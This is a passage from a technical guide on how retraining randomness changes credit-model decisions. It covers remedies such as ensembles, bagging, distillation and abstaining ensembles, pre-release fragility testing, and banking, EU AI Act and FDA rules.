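Some lenders have a fixed budget and approve the applicants with the lowest predicted risk until the money runs out. Retraining then changes who gets the loans but not how many are made. Ganesh and colleagues list this as a separate form of multiplicity, called allocation multiplicity.

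For scarce goods, the ordinary disagreement rate can look deceptively small. Each person who gains a loan takes the place of someone who loses one, so two disagreements correspond to one loan changing hands:

share of loans that change hands = disagreement rate × number of applicants ÷ (2 × number of loans)

Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants and 1,000 loans, and two training runs disagree on 3% of the applicants. Then 300 applicants get different decisions. Each loan that moves from one applicant to another changes two decisions, so 150 loans move, which is 15% of the total. With 5,000 loans, the same disagreement rate would move only 3% of them. A lender with a fixed budget should therefore set its limit as a share of the loans, because that measures how much of its lending depends on the training run.

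Scarcity also strengthens the case for randomizing decisions deliberately. Creel and Hellman suggest drawing one of the comparable models at random for each decision, so that one model's quirks don't count against the same person everywhere. An applicant rejected by 70% of the models would then have a 30% chance of approval at each lender. Ganesh and colleagues distinguish randomness that a developer controls from unplanned arbitrariness.

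The draw spreads opportunity less widely than it may seem. It does not help a qualified applicant whom every comparable model rates as risky, perhaps because past records contain few people like them. The lender would also have to defend the draw to people who, the survey suggests, will dislike it.

### Which limits each view supports

| View | Limit it supports |
|---|---|
| One fixed rule treats everyone alike | No limit on retraining variation in itself, but a limit on discrepancy if the lender has led customers to rely on stable decisions |
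| A decision needs a reason that does not depend on the seed | A low δ for single cases, with human review above it |
| Some groups should not bear more of the arbitrariness than others | The same ambiguity limit for every group |
| Nobody should be shut out everywhere by one system | A limit on the share of people whom all lenders refuse, with no requirement that lenders' models agree |
| Scarce goods should not depend on luck that nobody chose | A limit on the share of loans that change hands, or an open lottery among the contested applicants |

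A lender that hasn't settled the argument can still adopt the second and third limits together. The released model then decides the many applications on which nearly all the models agree, and a person decides the few whose outcome would otherwise depend on the seed. The fourth limit is the most likely to go unenforced, because every lender can meet its own standards while all of them refuse the same people.

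## Reducing variation that is too high

A lender whose model varies more than its limits allow should first find out what causes the variation, because some remedies reduce only the effect of the random seed, while others also reduce the effect of the training data. A few extra runs with resampled records show how much the seed and the data each contribute.

### Simpler models and more data

The cheapest remedy is often a simpler model, because the lender should already have trained one as a baseline. In Miller and Blume's simulation, some of the about equally accurate models were more stable than others. The table gives average flip rates for patients with a true risk of 40–50%, close to the threshold, with new training data in every run:

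| Model | Weights | Flip rate, 500 training cases | Flip rate, 5,000 training cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 6 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Logistic regression with squares and products of the inputs | 21 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Smaller network | 281 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Larger network | 33,841 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

The plain regression was the most stable, but adding squares and products of the inputs made it as unstable as the networks, even with only 21 weights. A lender can't assume that a model with few weights is stable. The simulation also favours logistic regression, because a model of that kind generated the artificial outcomes. On real records, a simple model may be less accurate, and it may make errors on the same people every time it is retrained.

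More data helped every model in this table, but it doesn't always help this much. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, trained networks to predict properties of molecules. When they increased the training set for one dataset from 200 to 968 molecules, the disagreement rate between models trained on different samples fell only from 18.2% to 16.1%. The rate was lowest (14.9%) at 800 molecules. Before paying for more records, a lender can retrain on a quarter, a half and all of the records it has, and check whether disagreement is still falling.

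### Averaging several models

If the lender needs the network's accuracy, it can train several networks with different seeds and use their average score. A group of models that decides together is called an ensemble. When the models' scores vary independently, averaging shrinks the spread predictably:

spread of the average = spread of one model ÷ √M

Here M is the number of models, and the spread is the standard deviation between training runs. Averaging ten models cuts the spread by 1 − 1/√10, or 68%. Zech and colleagues divided their 50 chest X-ray models into five groups of ten and averaged the predictions within each group. The standard deviation, as a share of the average prediction, fell from 54% to 17%, a cut of 69%. This close match is expected because the 50 runs were independent, but it confirms that the formula works for a large medical network.

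Averaging helps some applicants more than others. Suppose an applicant's average score is one percentage point from the decision threshold, and that the score has a standard deviation of two points between seeds. About 31% of single models put the applicant on the other side of the threshold, compared with 6% of ten-model ensembles. Averaging does not help an applicant whose average score is exactly at the threshold, because half the ensembles will still produce a refusal.

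If scores are spread evenly around the threshold, the overall disagreement rate also falls by a factor of about √M. A lender whose 3% disagreement rate comes entirely from the seed would need about nine models to reach 1%, and 36 to reach 0.5%. The compute needed for training and scoring rises in proportion to the number of models. Averaging can also make explanations more stable. In Black and colleagues' experiments on selective ensembles, it roughly doubled the agreement between feature attributions on the main measures.

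*Model Agreement via Anchoring* gives a rule for choosing the number of models. It applies to stacking, in which a regression learns how much weight to give each model's prediction:

average squared difference between two ensembles ≤ 4 × (error with M models − error with 2M models)

The paper recommends doubling the number of models until the average squared error on held-out data levels off. However, the error can seem to level off too early. If going from ten models to 20 lowers it from 0.1300 to 0.1295, then under the formula, two ten-model ensembles could still differ by as much as √(4 × 0.0005), or about 4.5 percentage points, on a typical applicant. For a plain average of independent models, the two sides of the formula are equal, so differences of that size would occur. Measuring the disagreement between ensembles directly is safer.

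Co-distillation is a compromise for when running several networks for each decision would take too much compute. Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained two networks side by side on the same data, with a penalty whenever their predicted probabilities differed, and then kept only one. Training takes twice as much compute, but using the model takes no more than using one trained the ordinary way. Disagreement between independent training runs fell from 15.2% to 11.5% on ImageNet, where accuracy rose slightly, and from 26.8% to 17.7% on CIFAR-100.

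### When the training data cause the variation

Averaging over seeds leaves the variation caused by the training data, because every model in the ensemble learned from the same records. If each model instead had its own independent sample, averaging would reduce both kinds:

variance with the same records = data variance + seed variance ÷ M

variance with separate samples = (data variance + seed variance) ÷ M

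The earlier applicant's score varied by 4 points across samples of records and 2 points across seeds, or about 4.5 points combined. Averaging the scores from ten models trained on the same sample with different seeds reduces the spread only to √(16 + 0.4), or about 4.0 points. Averaging ten models with separate samples and different seeds reduces it to √(20 ÷ 10), or about 1.4 points.

A lender with one set of records can imitate separate samples by bagging, which means training each model on its own bootstrap sample and averaging the results. Prastalo and Jablonka compared this with several other remedies on nine datasets of molecules and materials. They measured cross-sample churn, the disagreement rate between models trained on different samples from the same population. Accuracy differed by only 1.3 to 4.2 points between two ordinary models, but they disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of the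 test cases. These are the averages over the nine datasets:

| Method | Training cost | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 1× | 13.6% |
| One network, averaged over random dropout at prediction time | About 1× | 13.9% |
| Five networks with different seeds, same sample | 5× | 12.9% |
| Bagging with two networks | 2× | 10.0% |
| Bagging with five networks | 5× | 7.2% |
| Twin-bootstrap | 2× | 6.1% |

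Averaging over seeds changed the rate by less than one point on eight of the nine datasets and cut it by 4.6 points on the ninth. Averaging a single network's weights over the later part of training did not consistently reduce disagreement either. Bagging with five networks reduced disagreement on every dataset, by 40% to 54%, without losing accuracy.

Prastalo and Jablonka propose twin-bootstrap, which trains two networks together on different bootstrap samples, penalises them for giving different probabilities, and averages their predictions. It reduced disagreement by a further 45% on the median dataset compared with bagging two networks, which takes about as much computation. Accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average. The penalty needs careful tuning, because the strength chosen for the molecule networks reduced accuracy by 26 points in recognising birds in photographs. A much weaker penalty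 avoided this loss.

The results for bagging probably overstate what a lender would gain when it receives entirely new records. Prastalo and Jablonka drew all their bootstrap samples from one set of training cases. One sample contains about 63% of the distinct cases, but five together contain about 99%, so two bagged ensembles of five models each learn from nearly the same data. With enough models, the two ensembles would agree almost perfectly, although an ensemble trained on other cases might still disagree with both. On three regression tasks, bagging cut the differences by 29–32% with two models and 55–58% with five. These reductions are close to the 29% and 55% expected when averaging independent draws from one set of cases, where differences shrink in proportion to 1/√M for M models.

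The X-ray and molecule studies are compatible because their variation came from different sources. The X-ray experiment changed only the data order, so averaging over runs removed most of the variation. The molecule datasets had only 304 to 4,658 training cases, and most of their variation came from the choice of sample. A lender with far more records than that may gain more from averaging over seeds. In Miller and Blume's simulation, removing the seed's effect entirely would have narrowed the larger network's intervals near the threshold by at most about 4% with 500 training cases and 20% with 5,000.

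### Declining to decide

Even a large ensemble cannot give a stable answer about an applicant on whom its models split evenly. It can instead abstain, and the lender can send the application to a loan officer. Black and colleagues call an ensemble that can abstain a selective ensemble. Its models vote, and a statistical test gives the probability of a majority at least that large if the two leading answers were equally likely. The ensemble gives the majority's answer if this p-value is at most α, and otherwise abstains.

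This α limits how often the ensemble can get the majority wrong. For any applicant, the probability that it gives an answer other than the one most models from the pipeline would give is at most α. The table shows the smallest winning vote at α = 0.05 and the share of customers without a decision when only the seed varied:

| Models | Smallest winning vote | German credit applicants | Taiwanese credit card customers |
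|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 9 to 1 | 29.1% | 3.9% |
| 15 | 12 to 3 | 20.5% | 2.8% |
| 20 | 15 to 5 | 16.5% | 2.3% |

An ensemble of five models always abstains, because even a unanimous vote has a p-value of 0.0625. On the other five datasets, ten-model ensembles abstained in 2.6% to 5.9% of cases. If an ensemble abstains on more cases than the lender can review, the lender can train more models, though the German results show that this may not be enough.

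Automating these decisions would achieve little, because an ordinary ten-model ensemble got only 56% of them right. That ensemble was 82.2% accurate on the Taiwanese data, and counting every abstention as an error lowers this to 80.0%. The ordinary ensemble therefore classified 2.2% of all customers correctly out of the 3.9% in question.

Black and colleagues compared 24 selective ensembles for each dataset of tabular records and found no case in which one ensemble contradicted another, but they did not count it as a contradiction when one abstained and another answered. If 80% of all models from a pipeline would approve an applicant, a ten-model ensemble has about a 38% chance of reaching the nine votes it needs to approve, and otherwise it will almost certainly abstain. Retraining will hardly ever turn this applicant's approval into an automatic refusal, but it may well change whether a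 loan officer reads the application. When abstentions count as differences, the guarantee is much weaker. Two ensembles can then differ on up to 2 × (α + abstention rate) of the cases, which is about 18% for ten models on the Taiwanese data.

The guarantee covers only the kinds of variation that the ensemble samples. Black and colleagues varied the seed or removed one training record at a time, so their results don't cover a lender that retrains on a new year's records. Cooper and colleagues trained abstaining ensembles on resampled records, which covers more of the data's effect. In one version, every voter is a bagged ensemble, which reduces the number of abstentions but multiplies the amount of training. Cooper and colleagues also prove that abstaining improves their consistency score by construction, since an abstention never counts as a disagreement. A better score is therefore no evidence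 that the models have become more stable, and the lender should always report it with the abstention rate.

A single extra retraining can identify many unstable cases. When Prastalo and Jablonka ranked cases by how much the two models differed on them, the top 30% accounted for 48% to 83% of the changes found across ten models. This helps find cases to investigate, but few lenders could review 30% of their applications.

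### Training models to agree

A lender replacing a model may care most about how many customers get a different decision. It can train the new model to stay close to the old one. Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues (2016), in *Launch and Iterate*, did this by changing the new model's training targets. The target was halfway between the old prediction and the true outcome where the old model was right, and a weakened version of the true outcome where it was wrong. They tested this on three datasets with three kinds of model, none of them deep networks. The disagreement rate between old and new models fell by 14% to 46%, with little change in accuracy.

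An improvement is also easier to prove when the new model changes fewer of the old one's predictions. Suppose the new model is 91% accurate and the old one 90%. If they disagree on only 1% of cases, the new model is right in every disagreement, and checking about ten of them is enough. If they disagree on 19% of cases, the new model is right in only ten of every 19 disagreements, and Cormier and colleagues calculate that the developer would have to check almost 1,000 of them.

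Distillation mixes in the old model's prediction for every case, including those it got wrong:

training target = λ × true outcome + (1 − λ) × old model's prediction

Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021), in *Churn Reduction via Distillation*, prove that this is approximately equivalent to minimising error subject to a limit on how far the predictions may move. They trained an old network on 1,000 cases and a new one on those cases plus 1,000 more, and compared several methods. For each method, they used the setting with the least disagreement that was still at least as accurate as ordinary retraining. Distillation had the lowest disagreement rate on all 12 tabular datasets, including these four:

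| Dataset | Ordinary retraining | Starting from the old weights | 2016 method | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 10.0% | 8.4% | 8.8% | 5.6% |
| Electricity prices | 18.2% | 17.5% | 18.2% | 9.0% |
| Phishing websites | 4.4% | 4.2% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| Brain recordings | 48.0% | 43.0% | 27.0% | 2.0% |

The last row shows why a low disagreement rate can mislead. Two models that guess at random on a yes-or-no question disagree half the time, so a rate of 48% suggests that the ordinary networks had learned very little. Distillation could reach 2% just by copying the old network's guesses.

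The main danger for a lender is that the new model copies the old one's errors. Suppose the old model gives a group of freelancers a 60% risk of default, although their true risk is 10%, and the lender refuses anyone at 20% or above. With λ = 0.5, even a perfectly trained replacement gives them 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 60% = 35%, so they are still refused. If every new model learns from the last, the second replacement gives 22.5% and the third 16.25%, so the lender keeps refusing the freelancers until the third replacement. The penalty that steadied failure reporting in language models could also preserve bad behaviour.

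Jiang and colleagues found that using the true outcome as the training target wherever the old model was wrong worsened the trade-off between accuracy and disagreement. A borrower with a 10% risk sometimes defaults, even when the 10% estimate is correct. The lender should instead look for groups whose predicted risks differ from their actual default rates, and leave the old predictions out of the training targets for those groups. It should also use a stable ensemble as the old model where it can, because the quirks of one seed may otherwise persist through every later version.

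Another method corrects a set of models until they agree. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, repeatedly take the two models that disagree most and use held-out cases to find which is worse where they disagree. They then move the worse model's predictions towards the true outcomes and the group's average. A second step corrects models that are consistently too high or too low for similar cases. The lender can then train a single interpretable model to imitate the result. The method often brought disagreement close to zero while accuracy remained competitive, but it edited the models to make them agree, so their agreement doesn't show that a new set of models would reach the same consensus.

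Haghighat and colleagues describe an optional step that needs particular caution. They treat a training case as an outlier and reverse its recorded outcome when the models' average prediction strongly contradicts it. In lending, this could relabel a borrower who repaid as a defaulter in the training data because the models predicted default. If the models share a mistake about a group, the step would erase the evidence of that mistake.

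### Changes that only hide the variation

Fixing the seed only makes the model reproducible, and the variation returns when the training data change.

Choosing the run with the highest test accuracy doesn't help either. If ten equally good models split evenly on whether to accept an applicant, the decision still depends just as much on the training run, and that run's higher accuracy may be due to luck.

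A third false remedy is to make the model more confident. Bhojanapalli and colleagues tried a penalty that pushes predicted probabilities towards 0% and 100%. On ImageNet, disagreement fell only from 15.2% to 14.9%, while the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy grew from 3.7 to 6.2 points. A lender that sets interest rates by predicted risk would price its loans less accurately and gain almost no stability.

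### Testing the remedy

An ensemble also comes from a single run of its pipeline. Ten different seeds would give a different ensemble, so the lender has to compare whole ensembles. It can follow the example of the five separate groups of ten X-ray models, although five ensembles give only a rough estimate of the spread.

Reusing models to save money makes ensembles look too stable. If a lender draws groups of ten from a pool of 20 models, two groups share five models on average, and their scores differ by about 29% less than those of groups with no model in common. If only the seed varies, the lender can estimate the variation between ensembles more cheaply by dividing the standard deviation between the models in one ensemble by √M, where M is the number of models in it. For bagged models, this calculation estimates the variation between ensembles trained on the same records, but gives little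 information about how an ensemble trained on new records would differ.

To test the effect of new records, the lender can divide its training data at random into two halves, build a complete ensemble from each, and compare their decisions. This comparison will probably overstate the variation, because each ensemble learns from half the usual number of records. The bootstrap comparison will probably understate it, so together the two give a plausible range for the variation.

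The lender should retest on new applicants if it used the earlier ones to choose the number of models, the strength of a penalty or the rule for abstaining. It should count changes between approval and refusal separately from changes between an automatic decision and human review. If a model learned from its predecessor, the lender should compare replacements that trace back to different first models, because comparing a model with its own predecessor measures only how well it copied.

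The lender also has to repeat the accuracy checks, the stress tests and the comparisons between groups, because models that agree can all be wrong. On the three most imbalanced datasets that Prastalo and Jablonka used, predictions for the rarer class were two to four times as unstable as predictions for the common class. Few borrowers default, so a lender should report the results for past defaulters separately.

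## Making the test part of the decision to release

A fragility test is useful only if someone has to act on the result. The test belongs after the developers have frozen the training pipeline and before anyone decides to release the model. If they test earlier and then change the learning rate, the result describes a pipeline that the lender will not use. If they test after release, rejecting the model means withdrawing it when staff and customers already rely on it, so it becomes tempting to call the variation acceptable.

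Freezing the pipeline means not changing the code, the software versions, the training records, the hyperparameters or the rule for ending training. The lender should also state in advance which trained model it will release, such as the one from the first run on the full records. Otherwise a developer could pick the model with the most acceptable explanation, which is the moral hazard Kumar and colleagues warn about.

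### Testing again at each update

How much to repeat depends on what has changed:

| Change | Test before the new version goes live |
|---|---|
| New records, same pipeline | Compare the new model's decisions with the old model's on the same applicants |
| New setting, input or architecture | Repeat the full test |
| New chips or software version | Repeat a few runs with the old seeds, then the full test if they differ more than before |
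| New version from a supplier | Run both versions on the lender's own case set |

The last full test provides a benchmark for routine updates. Suppose it found that models trained on different samples disagree on 3% of applicants. If the new and old models also disagree on about 3%, retraining alone could explain the disagreement. If they disagree on 8%, the new records probably differ from the old ones, and the lender should find out how before it releases the model.

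Five updates that each change 1% of decisions look harmless individually, but together they can change up to 5%. In *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), the Prudential Regulation Authority advised British banks to track these minor changes. A lender can do this by comparing each new model with the last one that passed the full test, as well as with the one just before it. The authority also warned that checking every six months may not be enough for models that recalibrate themselves.

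### A test plan for a credit model

This example plan is for a small network that would approve or refuse personal loans. It uses the limits from the earlier examples, but another lender would need its own.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Decide whether the network can replace the logistic regression now in use |
| Model for release | The run with seed 1 on all 60,000 training records |
| Main runs | 100, each with a new seed and a new bootstrap sample of 60,000 records |
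| Extra runs | 20 with new seeds on the unchanged records, and five with every seed fixed |
| Baseline | Logistic regression trained on the same 100 bootstrap samples |
| Comparable set | Models with an AUC of at least 0.75 and no more than 0.02 below the best, measured on 5,000 applicants who play no other part |
| Ordinary cases | 10,000 recent applicants |
| Special cases | At least 800 applicants from each protected or small group, 1,000 recent graduates and 500 matched pairs |
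| Measures | Those in the table of limits below, plus interval widths for low, medium and high predicted risks |
| Signatures | The model's owner signs the plan, an independent validator signs the results, and a named senior manager signs the decision |
| After a failure | The logistic regression stays in use while the developers find the cause, change the pipeline and retest it with new seeds and new applicants |

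The validator should receive the signed plan before the first run starts, so that nobody can adjust the limits later. The division of roles follows the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023). Under these principles, validators should have no stake in whether a model gets approved, and one senior manager has overall responsibility for managing model risk.

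Suppose the test gives these results:

| Measure | Limit | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main runs outside the comparable set | At most 10 | 3 | Pass |
| Average disagreement rate, upper end of the 95% interval | 3% | 2.7% | Pass |
| Ambiguity at δ = 0.10, all applicants | 5% | 4.3% | Pass |
| Ambiguity at δ = 0.10, each group | 5% | 9% for the self-employed | Fail |
| Discrepancy from the model for release | 6% | 4.1% | Pass |
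| Accuracy on recent graduates, standard deviation between models without chance variation | 1 point | 0.6 points | Pass |
| Refused applicants whose main reason also counts against them in 90% of the models that refuse | At least 90% | 93% | Pass |

The model fails because of its result for self-employed applicants. The test included 800 of them, so the choice of cases adds a standard error of only about one percentage point, and chance is unlikely to explain a result of 9%.

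The lender could send every self-employed applicant to a loan officer. If 500 of its 10,000 yearly applicants are self-employed, about 45 of them are already among the 430 contested cases. The officers would have to review those 430 and the other 455 self-employed applicants, about 885 in all, but they have time for only 500. The lender therefore has to hire more reviewers or reduce the variation, for example by bagging, and then test again.

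The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) accepts that an urgent business need may justify using a model before validation is complete, with limits on its use or closer monitoring. A lender that makes such an exception should record who approved it, how many loans it covers and when it ends, so that the exception does not become permanent.

### What the report should contain

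The test report should include the signed plan, every departure from it, the number of runs that failed or fell outside the comparable set, all the results with their margins of error, and the decision with its reasons. The lender should also keep the prediction matrix, the seeds and the trained models. The matrix takes up roughly five megabytes for about 12,000 cases and 101 models. A hundred networks the size of Zhang and Chu's mortgage model would take up about 70 megabytes.

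The lender also needs the stored models after release. To decide which contested applications to send to a loan officer, it has to run every model on each new application and count how many would refuse it. Frohnapfel and colleagues suggest keeping a small number of accurate alternative models for this purpose.

A reviewer who cannot train anything can still check a good deal:

| Check | What a problem would suggest |
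|---|---|
| Recalculate the measures from the prediction matrix | The report contains a mistake |
| Score some test cases with the live model and compare the results with its column | The lender released a different model from the one it tested |
| Look for identical columns | The same seed and records produced two of the "different" models |
| Compare the date of the plan with the dates of the runs | The lender set the limits after seeing results |
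| Compare ambiguity at δ = 0 with the average disagreement rate | The two figures come from different cases or models |

The last check works because a case's flip rate can hardly exceed 0.5, and only cases with some disagreement contribute to the average, so ambiguity at δ = 0 must be at least about twice the average disagreement rate. A report with 3% average disagreement and 4% ambiguity at δ = 0 must contain an error.

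The reviewer cannot tell from the matrix whether the developer trained 300 models and kept the 100 that agreed best. The reviewer can make such selection harder by choosing the seeds after the developer has frozen the pipeline, then asking the developer to repeat some randomly chosen runs. If 20 of 100 columns are not what the developer claims, repeating three runs has a 49% chance of exposing at least one of them, and repeating ten has a 90% chance. On graphics chips, a repeated run may produce a slightly different model, so the reviewer should compare the difference with the differences between the five runs with fixed seeds.

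### Recommendations from researchers

Kumar and colleagues make four recommendations to developers, which are their own and not Bank of England policy:

1. Test the fragility of predictions and explanations before deployment, by training a wide range of competing models and adopting only those that vary little.
2. Use simpler models for high-stakes decisions.
3. Share models and code, so that outsiders can find and correct faults.
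4. Build in fail-safes and keep people involved in decisions.

The first needs some interpretation. A single trained model does not vary, so in practice the developer has to compare pipelines.

Sharing code is the hardest recommendation for a lender to follow, because its model is a trade secret and applicants could learn to game it. The paper mentions that reverse-engineered credit rating models contributed to the financial crisis of 2007–08. Publishing the test report would let outsiders judge the model's stability without revealing the model.

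In addition to the questions about fragility and simpler models, the paper recommends that regulators build automated tools to watch for weaknesses across the financial system that no single firm can see. Such tools could, for example, count the applicants whom every lender refuses.

Miller and Blume want hospitals to make stability checks a routine part of validation, not an optional extra afterwards. The credit plan covers all four questions on their checklist:

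| Question | Where the credit plan answers it |
|---|---|
| How far does a person's predicted risk move between retrainings, and does this depend on the level of risk? | Interval widths for low, medium and high risks |
| How often does the person's classification change? | Disagreement rate and conflict ratios |
| Are some groups or risk levels especially unstable, and are they close to a point where the decision changes? | Ambiguity for each group, and interval widths near the threshold |
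| Which modelling choices cause the instability, and could a more stable alternative perform about as well? | The 20 runs that change only the seed, and the logistic regression |

The checklist is a good starting point for a small organisation because it is short and applies to any kind of model. It leaves out explanations, acceptance limits and who is responsible for the decision, so a hospital could answer all four questions and still release a very unstable model.

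### Does the EU AI Act require individual results?

The EU's AI Act sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. Most of these duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops the system, rather than the deployer, the organisation that uses it. A lender that builds its own model is both provider and deployer.

Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that reporting one accuracy figure for a whole dataset is not enough under the Act. Their argument has four steps:

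1. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. The Act does not define accuracy, but in its request for technical standards, the European Commission explained it as the system's ability to perform its task, which is broader than the share of correct predictions.
2. Article 11 requires technical documentation for the authorities. Annex IV lists its contents, which include "degrees of accuracy for specific persons".
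3. Article 13 requires the provider to tell deployers, "when appropriate", how the system performs for specific persons.
4. If equally accurate models disagree about a person, they cannot make a reliable prediction for that person. The conflict ratio is therefore a suitable measure of individual performance.

They suggest that providers give deployers a tool that calculates the conflict ratio for every person the system assesses, and that deployers involve a human when the ratio is high.

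The second and third steps are open to doubt because the quotations leave out words. Both provisions refer to specific persons "or groups of persons", so a provider could argue that it complies by reporting accuracy for men and women, or for older and younger applicants, without examining anyone individually. Article 13 also applies only "when appropriate".

The fourth step has a different weakness, because models that agree about someone can all be wrong. A provider that reported a conflict ratio of zero as high individual accuracy would mislead the deployer.

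Frohnapfel and colleagues also acknowledge that the Act contains no criteria for choosing the persons to assess, and that a provider often cannot know who they will be. Their proposed tool would solve that problem, but they accept that it goes beyond deployers' current obligations. They also note that they had no court decisions to rely on. They write in their abstract that the Act requires performance information for specific persons, but in their detailed analysis they write only that the assessment can include it. The weaker claim is easier to defend. A conflict ratio is a reasonable way to provide individual information, but the Act does not clearly require it.

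They had expected most of the high-risk duties to apply from August 2, 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force on July 27, 2026 and postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month. The duties now apply from December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Technical standards may settle the question of individual results before then. A provider that follows the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the Act. The European standards bodies planned to publish them in 2025, but in early 2026 Frohnapfel and colleagues expected them in the second half of the year and did not know whether they would cover individual performance. A lender should check the current standards before it finalises its measures.

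### Rules for banks and medical devices

The British and American rules for banks cover retraining only indirectly. The Prudential Regulation Authority's principles took effect on May 17, 2024 and apply to banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Several of the principles support a fragility test, although none mentions random seeds:

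- The board should set thresholds for acceptable performance and tolerance for errors.
- Developers should, where practicable, compare a model with challenger models, which include "alternative implementations of the same theory". A retrained network arguably qualifies.
- Firms should understand and manage model uncertainty, including uncertainty that comes from modelling choices.
- The documentation should let an independent expert reproduce the results, which for a network means recording the seeds and software versions.
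- After a material change, firms should compare the model's output before and after with actual outcomes.

*PS6/23*, the Prudential Regulation Authority's final policy, combines the expectation for models that recalibrate themselves with the one for model changes. A bank therefore cannot exempt retraining just because it happens automatically.

In its roundtable slides, the Prudential Regulation Authority reported that firms' policies broadly lacked numerical limits for monitoring AI. It suggested deciding how much risk to accept before deployment, defining measurable triggers for renewed validation, and keeping approved fallback models and "kill switches" ready in case a model deteriorates suddenly. It also warned that SHAP and similar methods are likely to mislead when inputs are correlated, so a bank should not treat a stable explanation as a correct one. The slides present the authority's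 current thinking and do not add rules. More detailed rules may not come soon, since most participants at another series of AI roundtables saw no need for them yet, according to *Letter from Sarah Breeden and Sam Woods to Chancellor*.

The American guidance is less demanding. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued it in April 2026 to replace their 2011 guidance, and it is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The agencies describe validation before first use, comparison with other methods and regular monitoring as sound practice, but they set no enforceable standards. They will not criticize a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they may if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance covers an ordinary credit network but not generative or agentic AI. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management*, the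 agencies plan to ask for information about AI models, including those two kinds.

Under the American guidance, a bank usually recalibrates or rebuilds a model when its performance has moved away from what the bank expected. This trigger would miss changes in decisions that leave accuracy the same, so a bank that wants to catch them has to set its own limit on them.

Makers of medical devices that use AI can submit a plan for future updates to the FDA, the US drug and device regulator, which reviews it along with the application to sell the device. They can then carry out the changes the plan covers without a new application for each one, as Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains. The FDA's final guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). In an earlier version, the FDA (2024) recommended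 that a plan describe the intended changes to the AI, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact.

This arrangement would suit a fragility test well. A maker that expects to retrain its model on new patients could include a limit on how many patients' classifications may change. It would have to set the limit before seeing the results, and the regulator would know the limit.

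### Cost

Miller and Blume list the computing needed for repeated training as the first limitation of their method. A small credit network needs only a modest amount. If one run takes ten minutes, the plan's 125 network runs take about 21 hours on one machine. Reviewing 500 contested applications a year at half an hour each takes 250 hours of staff time.

The objection is much stronger for a large model. A developer can use fewer runs or repeat only the last stage of training, but will learn less. The plan at least keeps a cheap test from making a model look better, because the limit applies to the upper end of the confidence interval. In the example, the measured disagreement rate was 2.4% with a standard error of 0.2 points. With only ten runs, the standard error would be about 0.6 points and the upper end about 3.5%, so the same pipeline would fail. Passing would take roughly 35 runs.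 A lender that can't afford them should choose a more stable pipeline or leave more of the decisions to people.

### Bought-in models

A bank usually cannot retrain a model it buys, but regulators do not accept this as a reason to skip validation. The Prudential Regulation Authority holds the bank's board and senior managers responsible for bought-in models and expects the bank to satisfy itself that the supplier validated them to the bank's own standards. The Federal Reserve recognises that suppliers may withhold code and data but still advises banks to validate what they buy.

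The lender can ask for a fragility test in the contract. The supplier would train the alternative models and return their scores for the lender's case set, so it would not have to reveal its code or training records. It could also return a conflict ratio with each live decision, as in the tool that Frohnapfel and colleagues propose.

If the supplier refuses, the lender can still run its case set on every new version and count the changed decisions. This can detect a disruptive update, but it gives only one comparison per update and cannot separate deliberate improvements from random variation between training runs. It also cannot show, before the first release, how stable the decisions are. For high-stakes decisions, a supplier's refusal is a good reason to buy from someone else.

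### Box-ticking

A firm can also run the test, file the report and release the model anyway. The Prudential Regulation Authority found a similar gap between policy and practice in how banks classify their models. For example, some firms' policies might rate every AI model as at least medium complexity, while their inventories list such models as low complexity.

Limits and signatures help only if a failure blocks the release. The lender can enforce this by setting its software to install only models with a signed pass or a recorded exception. Internal auditors can then count how many models failed, how many passed after a change and how many went live under an exception. If no model has failed in several years, either the pipelines are very good or the limits are too loose.

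The auditors can check whether the test detects instability by submitting a pipeline that they know to be unstable, such as a network whose training stops far too early. The pipeline should still meet the accuracy requirement, because otherwise the comparable set would exclude its models before anyone measured their disagreement. If this pipeline passes, the lender needs to repair the test before relying on any other result.
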